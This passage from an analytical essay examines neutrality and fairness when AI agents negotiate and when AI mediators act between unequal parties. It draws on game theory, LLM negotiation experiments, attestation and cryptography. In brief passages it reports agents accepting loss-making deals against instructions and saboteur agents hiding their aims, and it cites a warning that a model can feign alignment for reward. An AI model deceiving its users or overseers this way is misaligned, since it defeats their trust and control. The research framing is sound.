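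A service could try to correct for this by running the negotiation twice with fresh copies of two models, swapping sides for the second run, and averaging the results. This cancels out the advantage of having the better model, but not a tendency that both models share. With Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2, the buyer's shares were 54% and 43%, which average about 49%. With Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, the average would still be 70%, because both pairings favoured the buyer.

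Giving both sides equally good agents also costs money. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) notes that using a leading model for every routine exchange is expensive and can conflict with the need for speed, privacy or running the model on the user's own device. The expense is easier to justify in a $10,000 dispute than in a $50 one. A cheaper option is to coach a small model. Oh and colleagues gave agents feedback based on their scoring system, which raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, from 0.99 to 1.41 when several products were for sale. GPT-5.1 still scored much higher without coaching, at 1.95.

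A harder problem is that the client may refuse to give up its own agent, which might have records of a hundred earlier disputes. Even if the client agrees, the mediator can't tell what other software the client consults. If one operator supplies both agents, the designer also has to trust that operator to keep each side's confidential information from the other.

Checking each deal against the party's stated limits is much cheaper, since an ordinary program can compare the payment with the limit and block any deal that fails. Instructions alone are not enough. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject loss-making contracts, yet the weakest model from each company accepted such contracts in 19% of negotiations on average. The rate was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the best ones. They recommend an automatic check on both sides' profits, but they deliberately left such safeguards out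 of their experiment, so it shows the need for a check without testing how well one works.

The check corrects only the worst mistakes. A payment of $1,800 passes because it exceeds the designer's $1,000 fallback. An outdated fallback would weaken the check further, so if a cheap small claims court would raise hers to $4,500, the program should use that figure. She could also set a higher threshold, such as $3,000, and require her agent to get her approval before accepting anything lower.

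An independent price reference can help guard against offers that are acceptable but poor. For the designer, it could be the usual fee for similar work or the $5,000 estimate of her claim's value. Two of the simulations suggest that giving the agents a reference isn't enough. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, both agents were given the retail price, yet weak agents still got worse deals, and some buyers paid more than retail. Shah and colleagues ran their scenarios with and without a description of the house and recent prices of similar houses nearby. Without this information, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in every scenario. With it, the median rose to between $230,000 and $233,800, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at $225,000 in most scenarios.

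The reference prices should therefore go to the person as well as the agent. Someone also has to collect them and check that the jobs are comparable. If a platform uses its own past settlements, the reference prices will reflect earlier inequality. For example, if a hundred designers accepted $1,800 because they had little bargaining power, $1,800 would look normal.

A cooling-off period gives a party time to reconsider or get advice before a deal becomes binding. None of the markets in Project Deal had one, since the agents closed deals without asking their users. But time alone may not help much. Participants later saw their results from all four markets side by side, and their rankings still didn't clearly favour the stronger model. Someone with only one deal has even less to compare it with, so the designer would need to provide the price reference at the start of the period.

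Waiting also harms her more than the client. If the payment arrives a week late, she loses $200 in late charges, and the client might use the time to withdraw. The mediator could reduce both risks by asking the client to put the money in escrow, keep its offer open and pay any undisputed part at once. The mediator should let her end the waiting period early, but only after she has seen the reference.

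### Would a warning breach neutrality?

Finally, the mediator could warn the weaker side. In the opening example, it could tell the designer that her agent is conceding five times as fast as the client's and that $1,800 is $3,200 below the estimate based on the documents. The warning would give her information she lacks without replacing anyone's agent, and it would be easy to send. But a mistaken warning could lead her to reject a good offer and end up with $1,000. The experiments by Liang and Xu, Zhu and colleagues, and Anthropic had no mediator, so they don't show whether people or agents would act on such a warning.

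The client could object that it agreed to a neutral mediator and got one that coaches its opponent. Stulberg's worry that parties will confide less in a mediator who prefers a particular outcome applies here.

But Stulberg also thought that a neutral mediator should tell a party when its aim is out of reach. If the mediator may tell the designer that $7,000 is unrealistic, which pushes her demand down, telling her that $1,800 is low seems no less neutral. A mediator that gave only the first kind of advice would consistently help the side with more power.

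To keep its warnings neutral, the mediator should announce the rule for giving them before the talks and apply it to both sides. For example, it could warn either party when a proposed payment is more than $1,000 worse for that party than the merits estimate. The designer would then get a warning for a proposed payment of $1,800, and the client would get one if its agent offered $6,500. The mediator wouldn't have to decide who is weaker, although the side with the worse agent would probably get more warnings.

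When a mediator warns one side, it must not use the other side's secrets. It can compare an offer with documents that both sides have seen, or report how an agent performed in published tests. It can't tell the designer that the client would pay up to $6,000, because it learned that in confidence. It should also remind her what she expects to get without a deal and leave the decision to her. If it urges her to refuse, it is acting as her adviser. A service may offer such advice only to weaker parties, but it should then tell both sides that it doesn't treat them alike.

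If the rule is public, the client's agent can aim just inside the threshold. Here it would offer $4,000, which is still $2,200 more than the designer's agent got. The mediator should send the warning directly to the designer, because an agent that ignores its user's instructions may well ignore a warning too.

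## Mediating between AI agents

When both parties use negotiating agents, a mediator can carry offers between the agents, or they can let it act for both of them. Game theorists studied mediators that act for both sides long before language models could bargain. Their results explain how a mediator can get selfish agents to keep a bargain, but that bargain can still be very unfair to one side.

### A mediator that makes the moves

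*Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) describes a mediator as a reliable device that players of a game can authorize to play on their behalf. Its moves follow a rule fixed in advance and depend on which players have agreed. It can't force anyone to take part, and players that refuse make their own moves.

A party that delegates its move consents in advance and cannot withdraw once it sees the result, unlike a party in ordinary mediation. So it needs to understand the rule before it delegates.

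Suppose the designer's agent and the client's agent have agreed to swap design files for a payment, and both must send what they owe at the same time. An agent cooperates by sending what it promised and defects by sending something worthless. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Each agent gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Two self-interested agents will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

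A mediator can now play for any agent that delegates to it. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects on that agent's behalf. Each cell lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

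If the second player delegates, the first gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. The same holds with the players reversed, so both delegating is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Both defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. But delegating never gives a player less than defecting and sometimes gives it more, so a sensible agent should delegate.

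### Stable but unfair

Suppose that when both players delegate, the mediator instead cooperates for both half the time and lets the first player exploit the second the other half. The first player's expected payoff is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, and the second's is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If either player leaves, the mediator defects for the other, so the player who leaves gets at most 1 and both keep delegating.

The rule could be even more lopsided. If the mediator lets the first player exploit the second with probability p, the expected payoffs are 3 + 2p and 3 − 3p. The second player has no reason to leave as long as 3 − 3p is at least 1, so p can be as high as two thirds. At that limit, the first player gets about 4.33 and the second gets 1.

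These players have the same options and the same fallbacks, so the inequality comes entirely from the mediator's rule. The rule also wastes value, since the payoffs of 4 and 1.5 add up to 5.5 instead of 6. Yet the mediator's operator could truthfully advertise that both players use the mediator voluntarily and do better than they would without it.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the stability result. If every player prefers some combination of moves to an equilibrium of the game, a mediator can make that combination stable. The mediator plays it when everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the equilibrium moves for whoever has delegated. The proof holds even when one player gets nearly all the gain.

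Fair mediators are possible, but whoever writes the mediator's rule has to aim for fairness. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found a class of mediators that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable even if groups of players could leave together.

When the parties' positions are identical, anyone can test the rule by swapping their labels and checking that the payoffs swap too. The coin-toss rule fails this test. The designer and the client are in different positions, so their mediator needs an explicit standard, such as the legal merits or an equal split of the surplus.

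Letting the parties choose their mediator solves only part of the problem. If one mediator would give each party a payoff of 3 and another would give one party 4 and the other 1.5, the parties will disagree about which to use. They will have to negotiate over the choice, and the side that can wait longer will probably get its way. An operator that depends on repeat business from clients also has a reason to write a rule that favours those clients.

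### Mediators that learn their own rule

A mediator can also learn its rule by trial and error. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained mediators alongside the agents that used them. In one game, each agent got 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, but the second agent could also sacrifice itself, which gave the first agent 5 points and left the second with none. A mediator trained only to maximise the agents' combined points learned to choose the sacrifice 85% of the time when both agents delegated to it, and the second agent learned not to delegate.

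The researchers then added two constraints. An agent that delegated had to do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stayed out had to do no better than it would by delegating. The new mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. Both agents almost always delegated, with expected payoffs of about 3.2 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Each would have got 1 without the mediator, so the first agent took more than 90% of the surplus.

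Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator's strategy fair in the sense that every agent that delegates does at least as well as it would alone. Both payoffs in the coin-toss example also meet that standard. The program favoured the first agent, without being told to, because giving the second less increased the total payoff.

If the mediator had used the Nash bargaining solution as its objective, it would have chosen the sacrifice only one time in twelve, for payoffs of 2.25 and about 1.83. If the agents could transfer points to each other, the mediator could choose the sacrifice every time and split the 5 points equally. That would produce the largest possible total and more than double the second agent's payoff compared with the original result.

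The length of the commitment also affects how the gains are divided. In a two-round game, if both agents cooperated, the first agent lost 1 point and the second gained 4 in the first round, and each gained 2 in the second. Mutual defection gave neither agent any points. When the agents could decide each round whether to delegate to the mediator, the first agent delegated only in the second round, and both ended with about 2 points. When they had to commit to both rounds at the start, the first agent agreed and ended with about 1 point, while the second got about 6. The longer commitment raised the total from about 4 points to 7 but halved the first agent's score. A weaker party should therefore be able to reconsider at each stage, unless the mediator guarantees it a share of the later gains.

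### When some agents use the mediator better

Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators with six language models of unequal ability. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. The models first proposed mediators and voted on them, then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The newer models almost always defected when there was no mediator. Adding mediators raised the average payoff across the four games from 7% to 70% of the way between the payoff when everyone defects and the payoff when everyone cooperates.

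The table shows average payoffs for five of the models in the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 3.

| Model | Without a mediator | With a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.28 | 2.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.19 | 1.75 |
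| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 1.31 |

Every model gained, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o grew from 0.56 to 0.78 points. Each pairing had only three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Sometimes GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best move, then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

Claude's average of 2.08 is higher than the score for mutual cooperation, so it must sometimes have got 3 points while its opponent got nothing. The mediator in the worked example could cause this, because it defects on behalf of a lone delegator even when the other side cooperates. A weak agent that cooperates but fails to delegate would get 0.

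A mediator that can see the other side's move could avoid this. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) considers mediators that can respond to the moves of players that haven't delegated. If only one player delegated, such a mediator could cooperate or defect on its behalf, matching the other player's move. In the worked example, it would still be an equilibrium for both players to delegate, since a player that stopped delegating could get at most 3. The forgetful agent would now get 3 against a delegator, although an opponent that defected without delegating could still exploit it.

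The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models performed best. Cooperation under the mediator became almost universal, largely because the weak models disappeared. This doesn't help someone who can't afford a better agent. She might benefit if the stronger agent proposed a good mediator, but that agent would then be writing the rule.

### A market that votes on its mediator

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a mediator in a 200-round simulated market. Eighteen agents, all using the model DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods. Each agent could make only one good. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. The agents bartered with a few neighbours, and any of them could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. After 50, 100 and 150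 rounds, the researchers added programs that always cheated, which made up 16 of the 34 traders by the end.

Before trading began, each agent proposed a mediator and all of them voted on the proposals. Each proposal specified what the mediator would do with a trade if both sides delegated it, and if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade on the proposer's terms, split the difference or cancel. The researchers ran the market once with this system, once with conversation alone, and once with each of six other mechanisms.

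| Mechanism | How it works | Average points per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator handles the trades that agents delegate | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | An outside program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Conversation only | Agents can talk and warn each other | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Whoever breaks a signed contract pays a penalty | 1,130 |
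| Reputation | Everyone can see each agent's record | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Agents pay a fee to accuse a cheat | 852 |
| Sanctions | Agents pay 1 point to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

Mediation outscored conversation alone by 359 points to 318 in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived, and by 407 to 283 in the last 50. Agents delegated 57.8% of trades, and neither side could cheat once both had delegated. Ng and Shen recorded no cheating in the remaining trades and suggest that the option to delegate deterred it. But agents also remembered who had cheated them, so they may simply have avoided those traders.

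Contracts did worse than conversation alone because agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due, and the extra steps discouraged trade. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, contracts had worked slightly better than mediation, so the best mechanism depends on the setting.

The gains from mediation were less evenly spread than those from governance. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.221 with mediation and 0.068 with governance. A common adjustment for inequality, multiplying the average by one minus this coefficient, gives about 1,212 for mediation and 1,200 for governance, which removes most of mediation's lead. Ng and Shen report that some agents gained disproportionately from mediated trades but don't identify them. All the honest agents used the same model, so a gap in capability can't explain the difference.

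The mediator also didn't protect anyone from a bad price. Its "execute_fair" option carried out the trade on whatever terms the proposer set. In the designer's dispute, it would make sure that a client who offered $1,200 paid $1,200.

The results are also uncertain because each market ran only once. The researchers later replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market. The most effective version reduced honest agents' points by 13.3%, but the first version raised them by 14%, which may show how much the results vary by chance. The agents' instructions included a sample mediator and described delegation as their strongest tool against cheating, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents can design a good mediator unaided or would choose to use one.

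### Agreement is a poor measure of success

A mediator can also join a conversation between agents without making their moves for them. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six training exercises from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Language models played the parties, each with a private ranking of the options, and the mediator decided when to speak and what to say. The researchers compared a generic mediator with one based on theories of how perceptions, emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication block agreement.

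When the parties were competitive, consensus rose by 10.65 percentage points with the theory-based mediator and 7.01 with the generic one. The theory-based mediator also responded 77% faster. GPT-4.1 measured consensus by inferring each party's attitudes from its messages, then scoring how closely each pair agreed on matters such as goals, terms and tone. Human raters agreed with its comparisons 91% of the time.

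The measure probably tracks consensus well, but it doesn't show which party conceded. If the designer's agent stopped objecting and accepted $1,200, consensus would rise. Since every simulated party starts with a ranking of the options, researchers could also report how highly each party ranked the final terms.

Some agents agree to deals they should refuse. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate packages of five issues. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 68% of those deals a party accepted less than its fallback. With reasoning on, that share was 15%.

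The study mainly tested whether agents could cope with a saboteur. The same five parties met in 20 games, and one of them secretly wanted no deal. A package needed four votes to pass, and every game had one that all four honest parties could accept. After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted the others and carried the scores into the next game.

In the main set of games, two models, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash, gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But these scores didn't significantly increase the rate of agreement. Agents also needed instructions on how to use them. In a second set of games, the scores and instructions together raised Grok's agreement rate from 45.5% to 68.5%. With the same instructions but every trust score fixed at the midpoint, the rate was only 49%. Gemini scored agents more accurately than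 Grok did but gained less from the scores.

The study had no mediator, but it suggests that a mediator warning agents about an unreliable party should also explain how to respond. The mediator should be careful about whom it labels unreliable, because one scoring method marked agents down for rejecting proposals that most others accepted. When Gemini used this method, most of the proposals from parties it distrusted came from honest hard bargainers, not from the saboteur. A mediator using such scores could mistake a weaker party's refusal of an unfair deal for sabotage.

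### When the mediator and a party share a model

Many services build on the same few language models, so the mediator may run on the same model as one party's agent. If both misread a contract clause in the same way, the agent won't notice the error when it checks the mediator's record. A different model, or a person, should therefore check the important facts.

A party with access to the mediator's model can also test its statements in advance. The client's agent could try a hundred versions of its statement on a private copy and submit the one that worked best. Suppose the effect of wording on the designer's estimated chance of winning follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 100 versions would lower the estimate by about 12.5 points on average. If the effect carried over to the real mediator, the designer's payment on the legal merits would fall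 by about $1,250.

The client could rehearse like this even if its own agent ran on another model, as long as it could rent the mediator's model. Keeping the mediator's model secret would offer only limited protection and make the system harder for others to check. A standardised record of the facts would protect the designer better. The operator could also pick the mediator's model at random from several tested ones after both sides have submitted their statements.

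It is less clear whether agents have trouble judging others built on their own model. In Sarker and colleagues' mixed games, Grok agents detected a Gemini saboteur more often than a Grok one, by 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. Agents could be worse at detecting saboteurs built on their own model, but Gemini agents also found the Grok saboteur harder to detect in one of the two sets of games, so Grok may have been better at hiding its aim.

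The operator's bias audit should therefore include a test of whether the mediator favours statements that its own model wrote. In the first run, that model would write for the designer and a different model would write for the client. The two models would swap sides in the second run.

### What changes when the parties are software

Operators can test agents before a dispute in ways that would be impossible with people. A mediation service could put each agent through practice games to check whether it delegates when it should and refuses deals below its user's limit. Such games would probably have revealed that GPT-4o delegated unreliably. The service can also rerun a dispute with copies of both agents on swapped sides. These tests should use invented limits, because a copy of a working agent may contain its user's secrets.

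Code can also enforce a bargain between agents. If the client breaks a promise, the designer may have to sue, but a mediator that controls both the money and the files can release them at the same time. Both sides still need proof that the mediator ran the agreed rule, and the mediator can't enforce terms outside its control, such as a promise to credit the designer publicly.

The harder problem is that an agent may agree to something its user would not. Some buyers' agents in Zhu and colleagues' simulations spent more than their budgets, and an agent could just as easily delegate to a mediator whose rule its user would reject. Checking the result against the user's fallback wouldn't be enough, because the mediator that gives the parties 4 and 1.5 would pass that check.

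A mediator should show a person its rule directly and get her approval before it accepts any delegation from her agent. For example, the designer's rule might allow the mediator to release $5,000 from escrow when it receives the files, and to return both the money and the files if either side fails to deliver.

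## Securing neutrality through rules, technology and law

Approving a mediator's rule in advance protects the designer only if the mediator follows the rule, keeps her answers private and doesn't serve the client's interests. An operator can prove some of this but has to ask the parties to trust it on the rest. The table lists six guarantees that people may mean when they call a mediator neutral.

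| Guarantee | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for each party | Nobody has to accept less than their fallback | How good the fallback is and who gets the surplus |
| Identical treatment when the parties swap places | The result depends on a party's position, not on its name or label | Whether the positions were fair |
| No reward for misreporting | A party can't gain by giving false preferences or a false fallback | Whether the rule is fair and the evidence genuine |
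| Confidentiality | The other side can't read a party's answers | What the proposal itself reveals |
| Proof that the agreed program ran | The operator did not substitute another program | Whether the program is fair or free of errors |
| Independence from whoever pays | The operator doesn't earn more by favouring one side | Errors and biases that nobody paid for |

A mediator can give both sides a veto and treat them identically, yet reach very different results depending on their fallbacks. An equal split of the surplus pays the designer $3,500 with the original fallbacks and $7,000 if a charity funds her lawyer. Both sides do better than their fallbacks in each case, so neither has a reason to use its veto. The mediator would also pass a test that swaps the two sides' positions. If the client had the $1,000 fallback, the client would get $3,500 and the designer $6,500.

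A rule that doesn't reward misreporting can still be unfair. A mediator that proposed $2,000 in every dispute of this size would give neither side a reason to lie about its fallback, since nothing they said would change the figure.

Even a well-designed rule doesn't ensure that AI agents report honestly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested agents in an auction where no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one, although its bids were usually close. The item still always went to the bidder that valued it most, so these errors did little harm. They would matter more in an equal split of the surplus, where an agent that understated the designer's fallback by $500 would cost her $250.

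### Published rules and logs

Publishing the mediator's rule lets people object to it before a dispute begins. The operator can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's files, to tie the rule to a particular version of the program. Changing one character in the files changes the fingerprint, so an auditor can tell whether the operator later used different files. For a language model, those files must include the model, its instructions and its settings, because adding one line about valuing quick settlements could change its proposals.

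A log can use the same method. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the previous entry, so an operator that secretly altered the designer's recorded fallback would also have to alter every later entry. The mediator should send both parties the latest fingerprint at each stage so that they would notice such a change. It must also add a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise the client could compute the fingerprint of every plausible fallback until one matched.

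A log like this proves that nobody changed the record afterwards, but the record may have been wrong from the start. If the model recorded the designer's fallback as $0 instead of $1,000, the log would preserve the mistake, so she still has to check her own entries.

Software can also enforce a published procedure during the talks. Albayaydh and Zhao put a program between two bargaining agents to check each message against the negotiation's rules before delivering it. Results varied less with this check for both models tested. But an agent can follow every rule and still accept a bad deal, such as $1,200.

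### Hardware that identifies the program

Publishing a program doesn't prove that the operator uses it. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is inside. When a program starts there, the processor computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation. The designer's app can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one an independent auditor approved. If they match, the app encrypts her answers so that only the program in the protected area can read them.

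The proof covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the program there sends her answers to a language model on another company's servers, the proof does not cover that model. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas, so both sides depend on the manufacturer to fix such flaws and on the operator to install the fixes.

The operator can also run the right program several times and pick the result it prefers. Suppose a language model's proposals vary randomly around $3,500 with a standard deviation of $300. An operator that generated ten and passed on the lowest would pay the designer about $3,040 on average, and could show a valid attestation for that proposal. To prevent this, each party can lock in a random number before seeing the other's, and the program can use both numbers to fix its random choices. Repeated runs should then give the same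 proposal. The program should also record every run in a log that the parties can check.

### Computing with numbers nobody else can see

Secure multiparty computation lets several computers calculate a result from private numbers that none of them sees. It relies on cryptography instead of a protected chip. One simple method splits each number into random parts.

Under an equal split, the designer gets $5,000 plus half the difference between her fallback and the client's. Her app splits her $1,000 fallback into two parts and sends each to a different server. The client's app does the same with its $4,000.

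| | First server | Second server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's fallback | 7,412 | −6,412 | 1,000 |
| Client's fallback | −2,950 | 6,950 | 4,000 |
| Designer's minus client's | 10,362 | −13,362 | −3,000 |

Each server subtracts the numbers it holds and announces only the answer. The two answers add up to −3,000. Half of that is −1,500, so the payment is $3,500. In a real system, the parts come from a range so large that one part alone reveals nothing about the fallback. The two servers could recover both fallbacks by pooling their parts, so organisations with no reason to cooperate should run them.

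This method suits a solver, which performs a limited number of calculations. Running a large language model this way takes far more computation than running it normally, so the interview would probably need a protected chip or a trusted operator instead. The method also can't detect a lie. If the client falsely enters $6,000 as its fallback, the servers will use that figure and produce the wrong payment.

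Encryption also cannot hide what the parties can work out from the result. The client knows its own fallback, the rule and the $3,500 proposal. Because the proposal is $1,500 below $5,000, the client can work out that its fallback is $3,000 higher than the designer's, so hers must be $1,000. Rounding every proposal to the nearest $500 would help a little, because the client could then tell only that her fallback was between $500 and $1,500. A payment based on the legal merits would reveal nothing about her fallback.

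### A language model as confidential third party

A language model can also hold both sides' secrets itself. Yang and Nyarko tested this in January 2026 with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, AI agents running on GPT-4.1 carried out Raiffa's post-settlement step. One agent interviewed each person privately, and a second agent read both interviews and proposed a new deal. Pairs adopted 87% of these proposals, most of which left the price unchanged and added other terms.

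The second agent had to know both sides' secrets to do its job, so confidentiality depended on it leaving them out of the proposal. The experiment was a fairly gentle test of this, because the participants had already settled the price and the researchers had told them that they weren't competing with each other for their bonuses. In a real dispute, a party might ask the mediator leading questions to learn the other side's secrets.

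An operator can test for leaks by changing one secret and running the mediator again. If the designer has said that the mediator must ignore her rent, it should produce the same proposal whether or not her record mentions the rent. A difference larger than the model's normal random variation would mean that the secret affected the proposal. Reading the model's explanation can't replace this test, because visible reasoning doesn't prove a model's motives. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that a model can appear aligned to earn rewards while keeping its earlier biases.

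### Who controls the mediator

Technical proof that the agreed program ran is of limited use if the client influenced the choice of program. Suppose the operator charges $50 per dispute and the client brings 100 disputes a year. The operator would lose $5,000 a year if the client left, but only $50 if the designer did. It could please the client without tampering with any proposal, by adopting a rule that splits the surplus equally instead of following the legal merits. That rule would save the client $1,500 in this dispute alone, even if the operator applied it consistently to everyone.

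A freelance platform that mediated between its own users would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would also earn commission on the client's future projects. Charging the same fee whether or not the parties settle would remove one incentive to push for quick deals. The operator could also let a board with equal numbers of freelancers and clients choose the standard of fairness. It could publish how repeat users' results compare with those of first-time users in similar disputes. The operator would still want to keep its large customers, but these measures would make favouritism harder to hide.

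The law could also impose duties on the operator. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's sensitive data as information fiduciaries, with duties of loyalty and care similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Yang and Nyarko summarise the debate that followed. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company run for profit can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They also thought the label might do little except delay stronger regulation of how such companies are structured. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law routinely governs people who owe duties to several parties. He also argued that the objection confuses a company's duties with those of its managers. For instance, a law firm's managers can have duties to the firm while the firm has duties to its clients.

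Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker when a mediator serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. Their experiment fits that description better than a service whose revenue depends on a few large companies would.

Mediation also creates a conflict between the two users, whatever the shareholders want. A mediator can't get both sides the best price, but it can promise never to use a party's information against that party, which is how Yang and Nyarko define the role. But if the designer truthfully reports a $1,000 fallback and the mediator uses it to propose $3,500, her answer has reduced her payment. A mediator that kept the promise strictly could not use private fallbacks to divide the surplus, which is another reason to prefer the legal merits.

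### Whose values come first

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, who did not all see their role the same way. One recalled a husband who "wanted the wife on the street". The mediator worked on persuading him until the couple reached what the mediator considered a fair agreement. Another, a divorce mediator, thought pushing people towards an agreement was overstepping, because it wasn't a mediator's place to say how they should resolve their situation. An AI agent that assisted both mediators would have to behave differently for each, or impose one mediator's view on the other.

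Even two mediators on the same case can disagree about how strictly to keep to neutrality. In a school dispute between Central American and Armenian students, a junior mediator built rapport with the Central American group by speaking some Spanish slang, then began telling the students that what they had done was wrong. The Armenian students withdrew. The senior mediator valued strict impartiality, while the junior one put more weight on rapport. The researchers imagined an AI agent that would alert mediators when they departed from an agreed plan, but realised it might treat useful rapport-building as a breach of neutrality.

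They concluded that an agent would have to decide whether to put first the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the mediation or the client paying for it. Any choice would conflict with somebody's values. The way a company sells or evaluates the agent could settle the matter without anyone intending it to:

- An agent scored on mediators' satisfaction may learn to agree with mediators.
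- An agent priced per agreement may aim for fast settlements, which favour whoever is in the best position to decide quickly.
- If a company trains its agent on user feedback, the preferences of heavy users may count for too much.

These predictions come from a design exercise with imaginary agents. The researchers did not test them, but the predictions closely fit the designer's case. Her client can decide quickly because it has lawyers and cash, and it would also supply far more feedback than she would.

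The researchers also pointed out that an agent may give too much weight to whoever presents their position most clearly. They imagined software that displayed both sides' positions and the range where a deal was possible, but treated a lawyer's extreme demand as a real limit. If a lawyer said the client would never pay more than $1,500, a chart showing that figure as the limit would make a bluff look like a fact. The software should label such a figure as a claim and show any evidence for it.

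In a dispute between unequal parties, an operator could reasonably put the law and the parties' safety first, then the standard of fairness both parties have accepted. The mediator's style and the host institution's preferences could affect matters such as tone and scheduling. The interests of whoever pays should not affect the terms.

### The case for a biased mediator

All of this assumes that a neutral mediator is more trustworthy than a biased one, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003) argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that the opposite is true in one important situation. He was writing about wars, where a mediator often has to persuade one side to make a concession by warning that the other will otherwise fight.

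In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig had an envoy warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but the leader didn't believe it. Haig tried to act impartially, but he sympathized with Britain, so he would have had a reason to give the same warning even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Serbia, and a Russian source said Moscow had told Serbia's president to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks the message was credible because Russia sympathized with Serbia and would have preferred to tell it to hold out. He acknowledges that another scholar disputes this account of Russia's preferences and of how much the threat mattered.

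More surprisingly, Kydd claims that a mediator with no preference between the sides has the same problem as Haig. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the client would pay up to $6,000 or only up to $3,000, and is choosing between a final demand of $5,000 and one of $3,000. The mediator has looked up how the client behaved in past lawsuits. Half the time, this evidence is encouraging and the chance that the client would pay $5,000 is 90%. Otherwise the chance is only 20%. If talks fail, the designer gets $1,000.

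| Evidence | Her average result if she demands $5,000 | If she demands $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | $4,600 | $3,000 |
| Discouraging | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| Unknown to her | $3,200 | $3,000 |

A mediator whose only goal is a settlement will try to get her to demand $3,000, because the client will always accept that. It will therefore warn her that the client is stubborn, whatever the evidence. If she understands this, she will ignore the warning and demand $5,000, and talks will fail 45% of the time. A mediator whose goal is to get her a good result has no reason to mislead her, so she can believe its warnings. She then gets $3,800 on average, and talks fail only 5% of the time.

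The argument assumes that the mediator prefers a settlement to a failure, has information of its own, and can lie without consequences. Kydd examined only how mediators give information about how far each side will go, and noted that they do many other things, such as making proposals. His argument doesn't show that a biased mediator would propose better terms. The client would also have no reason to believe the designer's ally when it warned that the designer was ready to sue.

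Later researchers qualified the claim. In the *Biased Mediation* model, parties who are very uncertain about each other accept a biased mediator as long as the bias isn't too strong, and the mediator then promotes peace as effectively as an unbiased one. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* discusses research that distinguishes a mediator's attitude to one side from the difference between its attitudes to the two sides. A mediator with close ties to the client might be less of a problem if it had equally close ties to the designer.

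Software may offer another way out of Kydd's problem. In a footnote, he criticises economic models that treat the mediator as an automaton, which follows a fixed rule even when that means letting talks fail. A human mediator who wants peace would be tempted to break such a rule at the last moment, so nobody would trust the mediator to follow it. An AI mediator can be such an automaton, and attestation can prove which rule it is running. If the rule is to warn a party only when the evidence is discouraging, the designer can believe the warning even if the mediator is not on her side.

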